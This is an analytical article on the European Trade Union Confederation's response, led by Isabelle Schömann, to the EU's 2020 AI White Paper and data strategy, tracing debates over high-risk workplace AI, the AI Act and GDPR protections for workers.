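# Isabelle Schömann and the ETUC's response to the EU's 2020 White Paper on AI

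## Isabelle Schömann, the ETUC and the Commission's two papers of February 2020

On 19 February 2020 the European Commission, the institution that proposes EU laws, published both a White Paper on artificial intelligence (AI) and a European data strategy, its plan for sharing and using data across the EU. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which represents trade unions before the EU institutions, responded the next day with a statement by Isabelle Schömann, the member of its leadership in charge of digital policy, and on 2 July with a full resolution. The questions at issue were which workplace systems an EU law on AI should regulate strictly, whether data protection law already covers workers well enough, and how much say workers and their unions should have over the software employers use to hire, direct and assess them.

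### The ETUC and its Confederal Secretary

The ETUC dates from 1973. Its members are organisations, not individual workers. According to the ETUC's *Organisation and people*, they now include 94 national union confederations from 42 countries, along with ten European federations, each of which brings together unions from particular industries.

The ETUC's procedure for adopting positions determines whose words the July resolution contains. Its constitution (ETUC, 2019) gives supreme authority to a Congress that meets every four years. Between Congresses, an Executive Committee decides what positions to take towards the European institutions. Each national confederation has one to five seats on the committee, depending on its membership, and the European federations, the women's committee and the youth committee also have seats. The committee must seek the widest agreement it can. If it votes,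 a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes to pass, and one that wins at least half but less than two-thirds goes back to the Secretariat for more work. The Secretariat, made up of the General Secretary, two deputies and the Confederal Secretaries, prepares the papers for the committee's meetings and organises the ETUC's approaches to the EU institutions.

A Confederal Secretary can therefore draft and speak, but cannot decide the ETUC's position alone. The July resolution is unsigned, and its letterhead names Luca Visentini, then General Secretary. A few of its sentences appear twice, nearly word for word, as can happen when several people edit a text. Given her portfolio, Schömann probably had a large part in the drafting, but the document does not show how large.

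Schömann, born in France in 1967, came to union politics from labour law. She holds a postgraduate degree in the subject from the Sorbonne, with a thesis comparing the right to work in France and Germany, according to her ETUC curriculum vitae, *Isabelle Schömann*. After eight years at a social science institute in Berlin, she worked from 2002 to 2016 at the European Trade Union Institute, the ETUC's research and training centre. She coordinated a network of union labour lawyers there and sat on the ETUC delegations that negotiated with employers over telework, stress, and harassment and violence at work. Towards the end of her time at the institute, she studied how the Commission's programme for simplifying EU rules affected labour rights.

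She then worked for the Commission from 2016 to 2019 as a principal adviser to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board. This independent body within the Commission checks the quality of impact assessments, which study the likely effects of major proposals.

The ETUC's Vienna Congress elected Isabelle Schömann Confederal Secretary in May 2019. Her portfolio included digitalisation, labour law, company law and technical standards. In May 2023 the Berlin Congress elected her Deputy General Secretary. Social Europe, an online magazine, still lists her in that post, and the ETUC's staff list still includes AI among her topics. During the debate over amending the EU's 2024 AI Act, industriAll Europe, the federation of manufacturing unions, carried her call for a separate law on AI at work.

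### What the Commission put forward

*What rights matter?* (Niklas and Dencik, 2021), a study of the responses to the White Paper on AI, explains that the Commission uses white papers to set out ideas for action, sometimes as alternatives, and to consult on them before it writes legislation. Because nothing in the White Paper was binding yet, it was a good time for outside groups to argue for what they wanted.

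The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) aimed to promote the uptake of AI and to address the risks of certain uses. To promote uptake, the Commission wanted an "ecosystem of excellence", meaning research centres, skills, finance for small firms and faster adoption by public bodies. By the Commission's figures, investment in AI in 2016 was about €3.2 billion in Europe, compared with about €12.1 billion in North America and €6.5 billion in Asia. The Commission's target for Europe was more than €20 billion a year over the coming decade.

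The second aim was an "ecosystem of trust", for which the Commission proposed a law. Developers and users of "high-risk" AI would have to meet requirements on matters such as training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Other AI would remain under the laws that already applied to it.

The two aims hang together in a particular way. The Commission held that lack of trust was one of the main things slowing the spread of AI, so that rules which made people trust it would also make them use it. It did describe trust as an objective in itself. But much of its case for legislating concerned the market: companies needed legal certainty, and one European framework would prevent a patchwork of national ones. The ETUC could live with that argument, but it was not the ETUC's own, which begins from the unequal power of employer and worker. The Commission touched on that relationship only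 briefly. It noted that employers might use AI to observe how their staff behave, and, in a passage on skills, it called the involvement of the social partners "a crucial factor" in a human-centred approach to AI at work. (Social partners is the EU's term for the recognised unions and employers' organisations that negotiate with each other.)

The data strategy was part of the same plan, since most current AI learns from data. The Commission wanted Europe to become the world's most attractive, secure and dynamic economy for using data, chiefly by sharing data across sectors. *A European strategy for data* welcomed that priority on behalf of the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body. The Commission expected the amount of data produced worldwide to grow from 33 zettabytes in 2018 to 175 in 2025 (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). It also expected a large share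 of the new data to come from industry, business and the public sector. Europe was strong in these areas but weak in consumer data. But data from a warehouse or a hospital is often about the people who work there, and the ETUC's objections to the strategy concern this data.

Personal data was already covered by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It requires anyone who processes information about an identifiable person, including employers, to have a legal ground for doing so. The rights it gives people include the right to see their data, to have errors corrected, to object to some uses and, in general, not to be subject to important decisions made without human involvement. Independent national authorities enforce the regulation.

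### The ETUC's texts, from before the White Paper to July 2020

*AI - Humans must be in command*, an unsigned ETUC text from before the White Paper's release, already contains most of the ETUC's later programme. The ETUC wanted ethical principles to be legally binding, and it wanted separate treatment for workers and consumers because one regulation "cannot fit all situations". It asked for data protection at work that goes beyond the GDPR. It also asked for a reversal of the burden of proof, so that an injured worker would not have to show how an opaque system had caused the harm. It objected to letting AI onto the market without proper testing, and it did not think AI should follow the rules of the financial services industry, which allow the release of untested products.

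Schömann's statement of 20 February, reproduced in the European Movement's *ETUC: Response to Commission strategies on digital and AI* (2020), is milder. She welcomed the Commission's commitments on privacy and safety, and warned of excessive surveillance and discrimination by biased algorithms. Her complaint was that unions needed more power, with a greater part in managing how AI enters the workplace and seats in the bodies that would govern it. She did not mention liability, the burden of proof or the GDPR.

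In the statement, Schömann invoked the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act against a suspected harm before science has confirmed it, and concluded that the strategy should be ambitious and "restrict its actions to high risks". Read literally, this endorses the Commission's plan to regulate only high-risk AI. That fits poorly with a principle meant for uncertain risks, and even less well with her own later view, since sixteen months afterwards she called the high-risk approach "questionable". A missing "not" would explain the inconsistency, but that is a guess.

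The consultation on the White Paper closed on 14 June 2020, according to the ICO's *European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the British data protection regulator. The ETUC's *Resolution on the European strategies on artificial intelligence and data* (2020) records that the ETUC replied to this consultation and to the parallel one on the data strategy, and stressed labour and trade union rights in both. Also in June, the ETUC concluded an agreement on digitalisation with the European employers' organisations, which includes a section on keeping humans in control of AI. The ETUC's Executive Committee adopted the resolution on 2 July, too late for it to serve as the reply to the White Paper consultation. The ETUC meant it as the basis for its work on the laws that would follow.

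In the resolution, the ETUC calls for binding EU law on AI that unions and employers could implement through collective agreements. It wants AI that affects workers' rights or working conditions to be classed as high-risk in principle. It also wants humans to remain in control, the precautionary principle to apply, and employers to bear the burden of proof. It asks for stronger GDPR rules for the workplace, a ban on intrusive surveillance with narrow exceptions, and independent audits of algorithmic decisions that affect workers. It says unions should take part in designing, introducing and monitoring AI, and workers should receive enough training to understand it. Its demands beyond the workplace include fair taxation of digital companies and tighter regulation of the largest platforms.

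None of that wording can safely be attributed to Schömann herself. She did sign a letter to members of the European Parliament on 7 June 2021, the ETUC's *European Trade Union Confederation Assessment of the AI regulation* (2021), after the Commission had proposed the AI Act. The letter ends with six demands, which she called "still valid" and dated to the previous October. They follow the July resolution's summary of its demands so closely that they clearly derive from it, regardless of the October date. The letter, the February statement and her later remarks to the press are the sources to quote for her personal views.

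### Who answered the consultation

The ETUC's response was one of 1,215 contributions the Commission received. Niklas and Dencik, who wanted to know what place social rights had in the debate, sorted the contributions by type of respondent and then chose 74 for close reading. By social rights they mean claims to such things as fair working conditions, public services and social protection, as distinct from civil rights like privacy.

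| Respondents | Contributions | Read closely |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 406 | 0 |
| Companies | 222 | 15 |
| Research organisations | 152 | 15 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 138 | 12 |
| Business associations | 130 | 12 |
| Public authorities | 73 | 10 |
| Trade unions | 22 | 10 |
| Others | 72 | 0 |

Companies and business associations together sent 352 contributions, sixteen for every one from a union. A Commission official reading all the contributions would have met business arguments more often than union ones. The ratio is a poor measure of how many people each side represented, since a single union confederation may represent millions of workers and a single business association thousands of firms.

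Niklas and Dencik also searched the answers to the Commission's questionnaire for keywords. "Privacy" appeared 226 times, "discrimination" 196 times and "GDPR" 186 times. "Collective bargaining", the negotiation of pay and conditions between unions and employers, appeared 4 times, and "labour rights" and "workers rights" appeared 2 times combined.

The form itself kept these numbers low. It had 16 closed questions and 10 open ones, and only one question concerned workers' rights, so respondents who wanted to discuss bargaining had to bring it up themselves. The keyword counts also leave out the position papers that many organisations attached, and a search for set phrases misses anyone who makes the same point in different words. "Workers" on its own appeared 49 times and "trade union" 38, so the subject came up somewhat more often than the figure of 2 suggests.

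Niklas and Dencik's close reading is better evidence. They picked submissions partly for their relevance to social rights, and they read nearly half of the union contributions but only about 7% of those from companies. Even in this sample, they found explicit references to social rights in just 15 submissions, several of which treated them only as a matter of discrimination. The unions were the exception on work, as all ten warned that AI makes it easier to supervise workers and called for training. Some went further, such as UNI Europa, the federation of service unions, which wanted "negotiating the algorithm" to become a real practice.

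It is uncertain whether the ETUC's own reply was among the ten. Niklas and Dencik name six of the union bodies, none of them the ETUC, and leave the other four unnamed. The ten did include ETUC affiliates, among them UNI Europa, industriAll and the public service federation EPSU, so the study covered arguments close to the ETUC's.

The unions sent only a small share of the replies, but before any replies came in, the White Paper had stated that AI used in recruitment or in situations affecting workers' rights would always count as high-risk.

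## Whether AI that affects workers should always count as high risk

That sentence made an exception to the White Paper's general rule, which would have exempted most workplace software from the new requirements. The ETUC wanted to widen the exception. Business groups thought it too vague, and some doubted it was needed.

### The test and the exception

Under the European Commission's general rule, an AI application would count as high-risk only if it met two conditions. The typical activities in its sector had to make significant risks likely, and the particular use also had to be likely to create such risks. The law would list all such sectors. The Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as the courts, border control and employment services. Regulators could judge the use by whether it affects someone's legal position or has a similarly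 serious effect, whether it could cause injury, death or significant damage, and whether people can reasonably avoid its effects. The Commission wanted both conditions because, for example, healthcare might well be a listed sector, but a fault in a hospital's appointment scheduling software would not normally justify legislation.

The White Paper gave two examples of uses that would count as high risk in any sector. One was remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, along with other intrusive surveillance. The other was recruitment and "situations impacting workers' rights", though the Commission did not define those rights. It included work because employment matters to individuals and because EU law already covers equal treatment in employment. Equal treatment is an obvious concern in hiring, but it has less to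 do with stress, the pace of work or unpredictable hours.

High-risk AI would have to meet requirements on:

- training data, which should be broad and representative enough to make the system safe and prevent unlawful discrimination;
- records of the data and of how developers built and tested the system, for authorities to inspect;
- information about the system's purpose, its limits and its expected accuracy;
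- robustness and accuracy throughout the system's life, including reproducible results;
- human oversight, in a form suited to the use.

Each duty would fall on whoever could best deal with the risk, such as the developer or the employer using the system. High-risk systems would be tested, inspected or certified before sale to check that they met at least some of the requirements. Suppliers of other AI could volunteer to meet similar requirements and receive a quality label in return.

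### What the ETUC wanted to add

In its July resolution, the ETUC welcomed the exception and asked for binding rules that would cover working conditions and career prospects as well as rights, and apply to "all employed persons". The Commission had written that these uses would "always" be high-risk, but the ETUC asked for less. It wanted them to be high-risk "in principle", a phrase that usually leaves room for exceptions.

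Suppose a chain of clothes shops buys software that predicts how busy each shop will be and assigns staff shifts accordingly. Retail was not among the Commission's example sectors, and if it stayed off the final list, the software would not meet the general test for high risk, however much it affected the staff. It would then count as high risk only under the exception for AI that affects workers' rights. If the rota denies someone the minimum rest between shifts that EU law guarantees, it clearly affects a right. But if it cuts a shop assistant from 30 hours a week to 18, or moves a Saturday shift at three days' notice, whether it affects a right depends on the contract and on national law. The assistant may have no right to the old hours. Hours and notice are working conditions on any ordinary understanding, so the ETUC's wording would cover the software.

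The assistant might not gain much from this. The supplier would have to check that the software does not put part-time women, for instance, at an unlawful disadvantage, keep records, and state how accurate the forecasts are. Software that passes these checks can still produce short, irregular shifts if the employer has set it to keep wage costs down. The White Paper's requirements deal mainly with the quality of the system and do not address the employer's aims. To change those aims, workers would need bargaining power, which the ETUC sought through its other demands.

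### The ETUC's reasons

The ETUC's basic reason was that workers and employers do not bargain as equals. A customer who dislikes a shop's recommendation software can go to another shop, but a shop assistant who dislikes the rota software may have to find another job. The Commission itself treated effects that people cannot reasonably avoid as a sign of high risk, so the ETUC could have made this argument in the Commission's own terms. The argument supports a presumption that AI at work deserves attention, but it does not show that all such AI is equally dangerous, because the inequality exists whatever software the employer buys.

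As evidence of harm, the ETUC said that Amazon's algorithms dismiss workers based on programmed benchmarks, with no human decision, and that Deliveroo disconnected couriers from its platform for taking industrial action. Its source for Amazon was a 2019 article in The Verge about a warehouse in Baltimore, where the company had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity in just over a year. The system there generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors, though Amazon told The Verge that supervisors could override it. The ETUC cited no source for the Deliveroo claim. It also said that the resolution did not cover the situation of platform workers.

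A later court ruling gave the Deliveroo example more support. On 31 December 2020 a court in Bologna ruled on the ranking system that Deliveroo used in Italy to decide which couriers could book shifts first. Couriers who cancelled late or failed to log in lost ranking, even if they were on strike, and the court found this discriminatory. The software had therefore penalised strikers, though in a different way from the one the ETUC described. But the unions won under existing anti-discrimination law, so the ruling also helps the business side. Examples from two companies show that such harm is possible but not how common it is, and the ETUC offered no figures on that.

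The ETUC also distrusted self-regulation, arguing that companies with an interest in the outcome would favour productivity and that voluntary guidelines have limited and uneven effects. That is reasonable, but the ETUC overstated the Commission's proposal when it said that AI outside the high-risk class would be subject only to voluntary self-regulation. The Commission had said that existing EU law would continue to apply in full. The ETUC argued more convincingly that this law had not kept up with AI. For example, the EU's framework directive on health and safety at work makes employers responsible for preventing risks, but legislators had not revised it with AI in mind.

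#### Precaution

The ETUC wanted the precautionary principle to apply wherever automated decisions could harm workers. It cited Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which concerns environmental policy. The Commission's guidance of 2000 had already extended the principle to human, animal and plant health, which makes the citation stronger than it looks. That extension would cover stress and exhaustion, which the ETUC mentioned, more easily than biased hiring or unfair dismissal. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2020), which advises the EU institutions on data protection, went further and considered the principle applicable to privacy and personal data.

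Irregular shifts are a familiar problem, and an employer can study their effects without invoking the precautionary principle. The argument for precaution is stronger for new kinds of worker monitoring. Even where the principle applies, it does not require a particular remedy. The EDPS noted that precaution can take the form of monitoring, labelling or liability rules as readily as a ban.

Neither the ETUC's text from before the White Paper nor the July resolution limits precaution to high risks, although the European Movement's version of Schömann's February statement seems to.

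#### The burden of proof

The ETUC's remaining argument was that employers should carry the burden of proof when an opaque system does harm. This had a precedent in the 1989 Danfoss case, which concerned a completely opaque pay system. The EU's Court of Justice held that if women could show they earned less on average than men, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. EU directives now shift the burden similarly for employment discrimination generally. The ETUC's proposal would extend this approach to other harms from AI.

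DIGITALEUROPE (2020), the digital industry's trade association, called reversing the burden of proof "a very sharp tool". It thought that claimants should normally prove the fault or defect, the harm and the link between them. It said that reversal might be acceptable in some high-risk cases, but that otherwise a producer might have to prove its innocence without knowing how the customer had used the product. This objection is weaker for employers, who know how they used the software, although they may understand how it works no better than the worker does. The ETUC left the division of responsibility unclear. It put the burden of proof on employers but said that liability should rest on "developers, coders, AI designers and business", and many coders are employees.

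The Commission later proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their case. It then announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal. The ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit* warned that workers would find it harder to get redress for accidents, unfair dismissals and biased hiring, and that the workers who operate the systems could end up liable.

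### The case against a blanket category

*Deploying AI* (2020), by the World Employment Confederation-Europe, called the proposal to classify all AI related to recruitment and workers' rights as high-risk "insufficiently substantiated and specific". The confederation represents employment agencies, whose business is recruitment, so the proposal would have put much of their software in the strictest class. The confederation argued that the Commission had not shown where AI in human resources falls outside existing law. It said the GDPR already covered the main concerns and could not be judged a failure so early. It also thought heavy regulation might put at risk AI's ability to speed up hiring, guarantee every candidate an answer and help prevent discrimination.

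The complaint about specificity is strong. Payroll software affects the right to be paid, and a leave calendar affects the right to holiday. If either contains some AI, a literal reading of the exception makes it high-risk, and its maker faces an assessment designed for much more dangerous products. The ETUC's wording makes the problem worse, because almost anything an employer installs, even heating controls, affects working conditions somehow. Small suppliers would pay for checks on harmless products, and the authorities would have less time to examine hiring tools that reject people unfairly.

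DIGITALEUROPE also worried about open-ended exceptions. It wanted regulators to consider how likely a harm is as well as how severe, and to weigh the benefits of AI, including the chance to replace biased human decisions. It also found the Commission's test circular, since an application would be high-risk if its use was likely to create significant risks. In *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the German think tank cep, Gasparotti, Harta and Hoffmann (2020) supported a risk-based law but complained that the Commission had not explained when a risk becomes "significant", or who would decide. DIGITALEUROPE also proposed dropping "immaterial damages" from the definition of risk. This would have hurt workers in particular, because much of what the ETUC feared was immaterial, such as distress and loss of privacy.

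The claim that existing law is enough is less convincing, partly because the World Employment Confederation-Europe itself pointed to a problem with hiring software that existing law left unsolved. It complained that businesses could not use the data needed to detect bias in the software, because the law treats them as sensitive, and it asked for a "safe space" in which businesses could use them. The AI Act's high-risk rules, which the agencies had opposed, later gave them part of what they wanted. Article 10 allows suppliers of high-risk systems to process such data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias.

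The EDPS agreed with business that extra rules appeared unnecessary for the risks AI poses to people whose data it processes, since the GDPR already increases an organisation's duties as the risk rises. But it was closer to the unions in finding the White Paper's idea of high risk "too narrow". It wanted the sector to be only a reason to presume that the risk needs assessing. The EESC likewise warned that requiring both a risky sector and a risky use could leave dangerous loopholes.

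The EDPS also objected to the sharp line between the classes. The GDPR places basic duties on all processing of personal data and more on riskier processing, whereas the White Paper would place none of its added duties on applications below the high-risk line. If the Commission did legislate, the EDPS wanted some safeguards for all AI, such as documentation, openness about a system's goals and design, and a means of redress.

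For the rota software, this looks better than either the ETUC's answer or the employers'. Staff could find out what the software is designed to achieve and challenge its results, without anyone first having to decide whether a lost Saturday shift is a matter of rights. It would probably cost the supplier less than full high-risk treatment. The ETUC came close to this idea in its July resolution, which accepted that documentation and transparency requirements could vary with a system's function and risks, but it did not apply the idea to its demand on classification.

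### From the White Paper to the AI Act

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it dropped the sector condition. Annex III of the proposal listed high-risk uses directly, and one of its eight headings was employment, the management of workers and access to self-employment. That heading covered recruitment, decisions on promotion and dismissal, task allocation, and the monitoring and evaluation of workers. Such a list largely answers the complaint about vagueness.

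In an ETUC letter of June 2021, Schömann told members of the European Parliament that the Commission had "failed to address the workplace dimension" in its proposed AI regulation. The letter closely follows the public statement in the ETUC's *Commission's proposal for a regulation on Artificial Intelligence*. Taken literally, her claim is wrong, because the proposal covered recruitment, task allocation and evaluation, as she acknowledges in the letter. It makes more sense as a complaint that the Commission had regulated AI as a product and given workers' representatives no real part in the process.

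She also went further than the ETUC had in 2020, asking for *any* AI system in the workplace to count as high-risk. That would include a spam filter, although the list of demands at the end of the letter keeps the narrower wording about rights and working conditions. Her reason was that systems which look harmless can damage workers' health or privacy, alone or in combination. This concern has some merit. A door-entry system, a rota and a till that logs each sale may be harmless separately, but together they can give an employer a detailed record of someone's day. A list that classifies each use separately can easily miss that risk. Requiring employers to assess their systems together would address it more directly than classing every system as high-risk.

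BusinessEurope, the main European employers' confederation, by contrast wanted fewer uses of AI to count as high risk. In *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (2021), it accepted that some uses listed in Annex III needed special requirements, but it called for objective criteria to narrow the list, and for high-risk rules only where there was a clear, demonstrated gap in existing law.

In the Act that the Parliament and the member states adopted in 2024, the employment entry in Annex III still covers recruitment, promotion, dismissal and monitoring. The legislators moved the text towards the ETUC's position by adding decisions "affecting terms of work-related relationships". But they also narrowed task allocation, which now counts only if it is based on a person's behaviour or personal traits.

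They also added exemptions in Article 6(3). A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, it must do one of four limited things: carry out a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare for a later assessment. Suppliers decide themselves whether an exemption applies and must document their reasons. No exemption applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or performance at work.

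How the Act treats the clothes shops' software therefore depends on how the software assigns shifts. If it matches forecasts of customer numbers to the hours that staff say they can work, it does not allocate tasks by behaviour or traits, and the supplier can fairly argue that the Act's high-risk rules do not apply. A union could reply that software that sets how many hours people get also affects the terms of their employment. If the software gives the best shifts to the people with the highest sales or the fewest absences, it falls within the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the supplier cannot claim an exemption because the software profiles staff.

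The Act did not adopt Schömann's position on who should check these systems. Her letter had asked that, at a minimum, an authorised third party assess employment systems, but Article 43 has suppliers carry out the assessment themselves. The letter had also asked for a ban on testing workplace AI in "regulatory sandboxes", where companies try out new systems under a regulator's supervision. The Act relies on technical standards to spell out its requirements, which the ETUC had opposed, arguing that private business interests lead the bodies that write them. In remarks published by industriAll Europe, Schömann later called the Act "an important first step" but said it had done little about the rapid spread of AI in workplaces.

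The requirements for employment systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the Digital Omnibus, a regulation amending the Act, came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, equal-treatment and data protection law still apply to a biased hiring tool, but its supplier does not have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, an arrangement close to what the employment agencies wanted in 2020.

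The amendment also affects people who work with machines. It moved the safeguards for AI in machinery from the Act's high-risk regime to the separate Machinery Regulation, where replacement rules are not yet ready. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, the ETUC objected that workers could have to wait until August 2028 for those rules.

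## Whether the GDPR protects workers' data well enough

Until the AI Act's rules for employment systems apply, the GDPR remains the main EU law on software that uses workers' data. In July 2020 the ETUC called the GDPR inadequate for the workplace and asked the EU to strengthen it. The Commission has since proposed loosening it, and unions are now defending its existing provisions.

### The rules in dispute

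Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal grounds for processing personal data. Four of them matter most at work: the processing is necessary for the employment contract, a law requires it, the employer has a legitimate interest that the worker's interests do not outweigh, or the worker consents. An employer needs bank details to pay wages, so it can process them under the contract. A camera over a loading bay would usually rest on legitimate interest.

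Consent must be freely given, and the worker can withdraw it at any time. It is a weak legal ground for processing workers' data because refusing may have consequences for the worker. Someone on a temporary contract who is asked to accept location tracking will probably worry that refusing could affect the contract's renewal. The GDPR does not exclude consent between employer and employee, but its preamble warns against relying on it where one side is clearly stronger. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, accepts it only in exceptional cases. It gives the example of a film crew in an office, where staff can freely refuse to appear if they get equivalent desks elsewhere in the building.

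Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. It allows them when they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to step in and can contest the decision.

The word "solely" gives employers an obvious way out, since they can have a manager approve whatever the software recommends. But courts have examined whether such human review is meaningful. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, describes the case of four Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed after its systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention, because it had not proved that its reviewers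 had enough information and authority to change the outcome. The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly in 2023, holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

Article 88 allows, but does not require, member states to set more specific rules for employees' data, by law or through collective agreements. Any such rules must include safeguards for workers' dignity and fundamental rights, with particular attention to transparency, transfers within a group of companies, and monitoring.

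### Article 88 as leverage

The ETUC found it "unfortunate" that neither of the Commission's papers mentioned Article 88 of the GDPR, which it thought could serve as leverage for better protection in recruitment, performance management, work planning and dismissals. It did not explain what the Commission should have done with the article. The Commission could have encouraged governments and social partners to use it, but requiring them to would have meant amending the GDPR.

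Two later rulings of the Court of Justice show the effect of Article 88. Case C-34/21, decided in March 2023, concerned school lessons that the education ministry of the German state of Hesse livestreamed during the pandemic. The ministry asked pupils or their parents for consent but not the teachers, relying on a state law that allowed data processing necessary for employment. The Court held that a rule that merely repeats the GDPR's general conditions does not qualify under Article 88. National courts must disregard such a rule unless it meets the GDPR's requirements for a legal ground in some other way. The judgment also cast doubt on Germany's federal law, which had very similar wording.

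Case C-65/23, decided in December 2024, concerned an agreement between a German company and its works council, the body that staff elect to represent them. The company was testing Workday, a cloud-based personnel system, and sent its American parent more employee data than the agreement allowed, including salaries and tax numbers. The EU's Court of Justice held that agreements under Article 88 must comply with the rest of the GDPR, including the requirement that processing be necessary, and that judges may fully review whether they do. Germany's Federal Labour Court later awarded €200 to the employee who had sued.

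Collective agreements can add to the GDPR's protection but cannot reduce it. This helps workers whose representatives have negotiated a poor agreement. It also limits unions' and employers' freedom to settle matters between themselves, a freedom the ETUC elsewhere insists on protecting.

### Rights the ETUC wanted workers to have

Much of what the ETUC asked for in 2020 was already law.

| Subject | What the GDPR already provides | What the ETUC wanted |
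|---|---|---|
| Information | Employers must tell workers the purposes, legal ground and recipients of processing | The same information for workers' representatives, and the place of storage |
| Access | Workers can obtain a copy of their data | Union help in using the right |
| Erasure | Workers can have data deleted, unless the employer has a legal reason to keep it | To "extend" the right to work, where it already applies |
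| Portability | Workers can transfer data they provided, if processing is automated and rests on consent or a contract | Transfer of workers' ratings |
| Objection | Workers can object to processing based on legitimate interest, though an employer with compelling grounds may continue | Full use of the right at work |

Ratings are the clearest case where the ETUC needed new law. The GDPR's right to portability covers only data that a person provides, so it probably does not cover the ratings customers give a courier, and a courier who changes platform starts again without any. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work gave platform workers the right to take their ratings with them, but employees in ordinary jobs still lack it.

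The ETUC also wanted unions to monitor whether AI systems comply with the GDPR and to inform the data protection authorities about conditions at particular workplaces. This role may matter more than any new right, because a worker who suspects unlawful monitoring seldom has the time or expertise to prove it alone.

### The argument about consent

Before the White Paper appeared, the ETUC wrote that evidence shows workers' consent is "usually forced", but cited none. In its July resolution, the ETUC is less consistent. It calls workers' freely given consent "key" whenever an employer processes their data, but then says consent cannot be the legal ground for most processing at work because the employment relationship is unequal. Finally, it accepts consent as a ground, but in principle only if a collective agreement supports it and the worker renews it as the processing continues.

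The ETUC's response is inconsistent in treating consent as both essential to all data processing and unsuitable for most of it. If every use of data depended on consent, an employer could not lawfully process the data needed to pay a worker who had withdrawn it. The ETUC may have meant only that workers should understand and accept what happens to their data, whatever the legal ground. But it used the GDPR's definition of consent, which makes that reading harder to support. It also attributed the limit on consent to the GDPR, although the wording comes almost verbatim from the data protection authorities' guidelines.

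The demand for a collective agreement makes more sense. If one worker cannot safely refuse consent, a union that can refuse for everyone solves part of the problem. The GDPR's preamble allows collective agreements to set conditions for consent at work.

Yet a union's agreement does not make it safe for an individual worker to refuse. Suppose a union accepts wristbands that track warehouse staff, provided that each worker consents. A temporary worker hoping for a permanent job may still feel unable to say no, and after C-65/23 the agreement cannot make that consent valid. In a workplace with no union, the ETUC's rule would cast doubt even on a worker's consent to a photograph on the company website. The words "in principle" in the rule allow for exceptions, but the ETUC did not describe them. A simpler rule would bar employers from relying on consent for monitoring and allow it for other purposes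 if the worker can refuse without any disadvantage.

### Surveillance

The ETUC asked the Commission to ban "intrusive surveillance technologies", including facial recognition and other biometrics, analytics that make algorithmic predictions, and chip implants. It would allow biometric systems only in exceptional circumstances set out in law or a collective agreement. The ETUC argued that surveillance at work is not legitimate or proportionate by default, and that it threatens freedom of association.

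The list is too broad in one respect, because it includes analytical tools that make predictions without monitoring anyone, such as software that forecasts how many parcels will arrive on Monday. A workable ban would have to concern predictions about individual workers. The ETUC's position on biometrics was closer to existing law than its language suggests, because Article 9 of the GDPR already prohibits the use of biometric data to identify people, with exceptions. One exception covers employment obligations where a law or collective agreement provides safeguards. The ETUC's proposal would mainly have stopped employers from relying on another exception, workers' explicit consent.

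Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythm. A call centre may not use voice analysis to check whether its agents sound angry, but the ban does not cover software that infers their mood from the content of their emails. The Act also prohibits using biometric data to infer whether someone belongs to a trade union. The ETUC had not included emotion recognition in its list, and facial recognition, which it had included, remains lawful at work under some conditions.

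Newer monitoring tools may fall outside these bans. *Künstliche Intelligenz darf unterstützen, aber nicht ausspionieren* (2026), a statement by the Austrian trade union federation ÖGB, criticises "Smart Reports", a feature from the AI company Anthropic. Companies can use it to analyse how their staff use AI, including which uses count as inefficient or private, and under some settings they can trace the results to individuals. The federation warns of possible misuse but does not report a case of it. The GDPR would apply to any results about identifiable workers, so an employer would need a legal ground and would have to inform those workers.

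### Data altruism and the large platforms

The ETUC's doubts about consent also shaped its reply to the data strategy. The Commission wanted to make "data altruism" easier, so that people could allow their data to be used for the public good. The ETUC suspected that the purposes might turn out to be commercial, and worried about surveillance in employment. Staff may find it awkward to decline if their employer invites them to donate fitness tracker readings to medical research, even if the employer's motives are good.

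The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 partly addressed the commercial worry by requiring registered data altruism organisations to be non-profit. It also provided for a standard European consent form. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating text from June 2026, treats both that form and the duty on governments to have national data altruism policies as unnecessary regulation.

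The ETUC was more favourable to interoperability, the ability of different systems to exchange data. It wanted legal rules on interoperability so that European providers could enter markets dominated by a few companies. It also wanted tighter regulation of the largest platforms that would take account of working conditions as well as competition. The Digital Markets Act of 2022 later imposed some interoperability duties on such platforms, but its purpose is to keep markets open and fair, not to improve working conditions. The ETUC did not address the possibility that systems that exchange data easily can also pass on data about workers.

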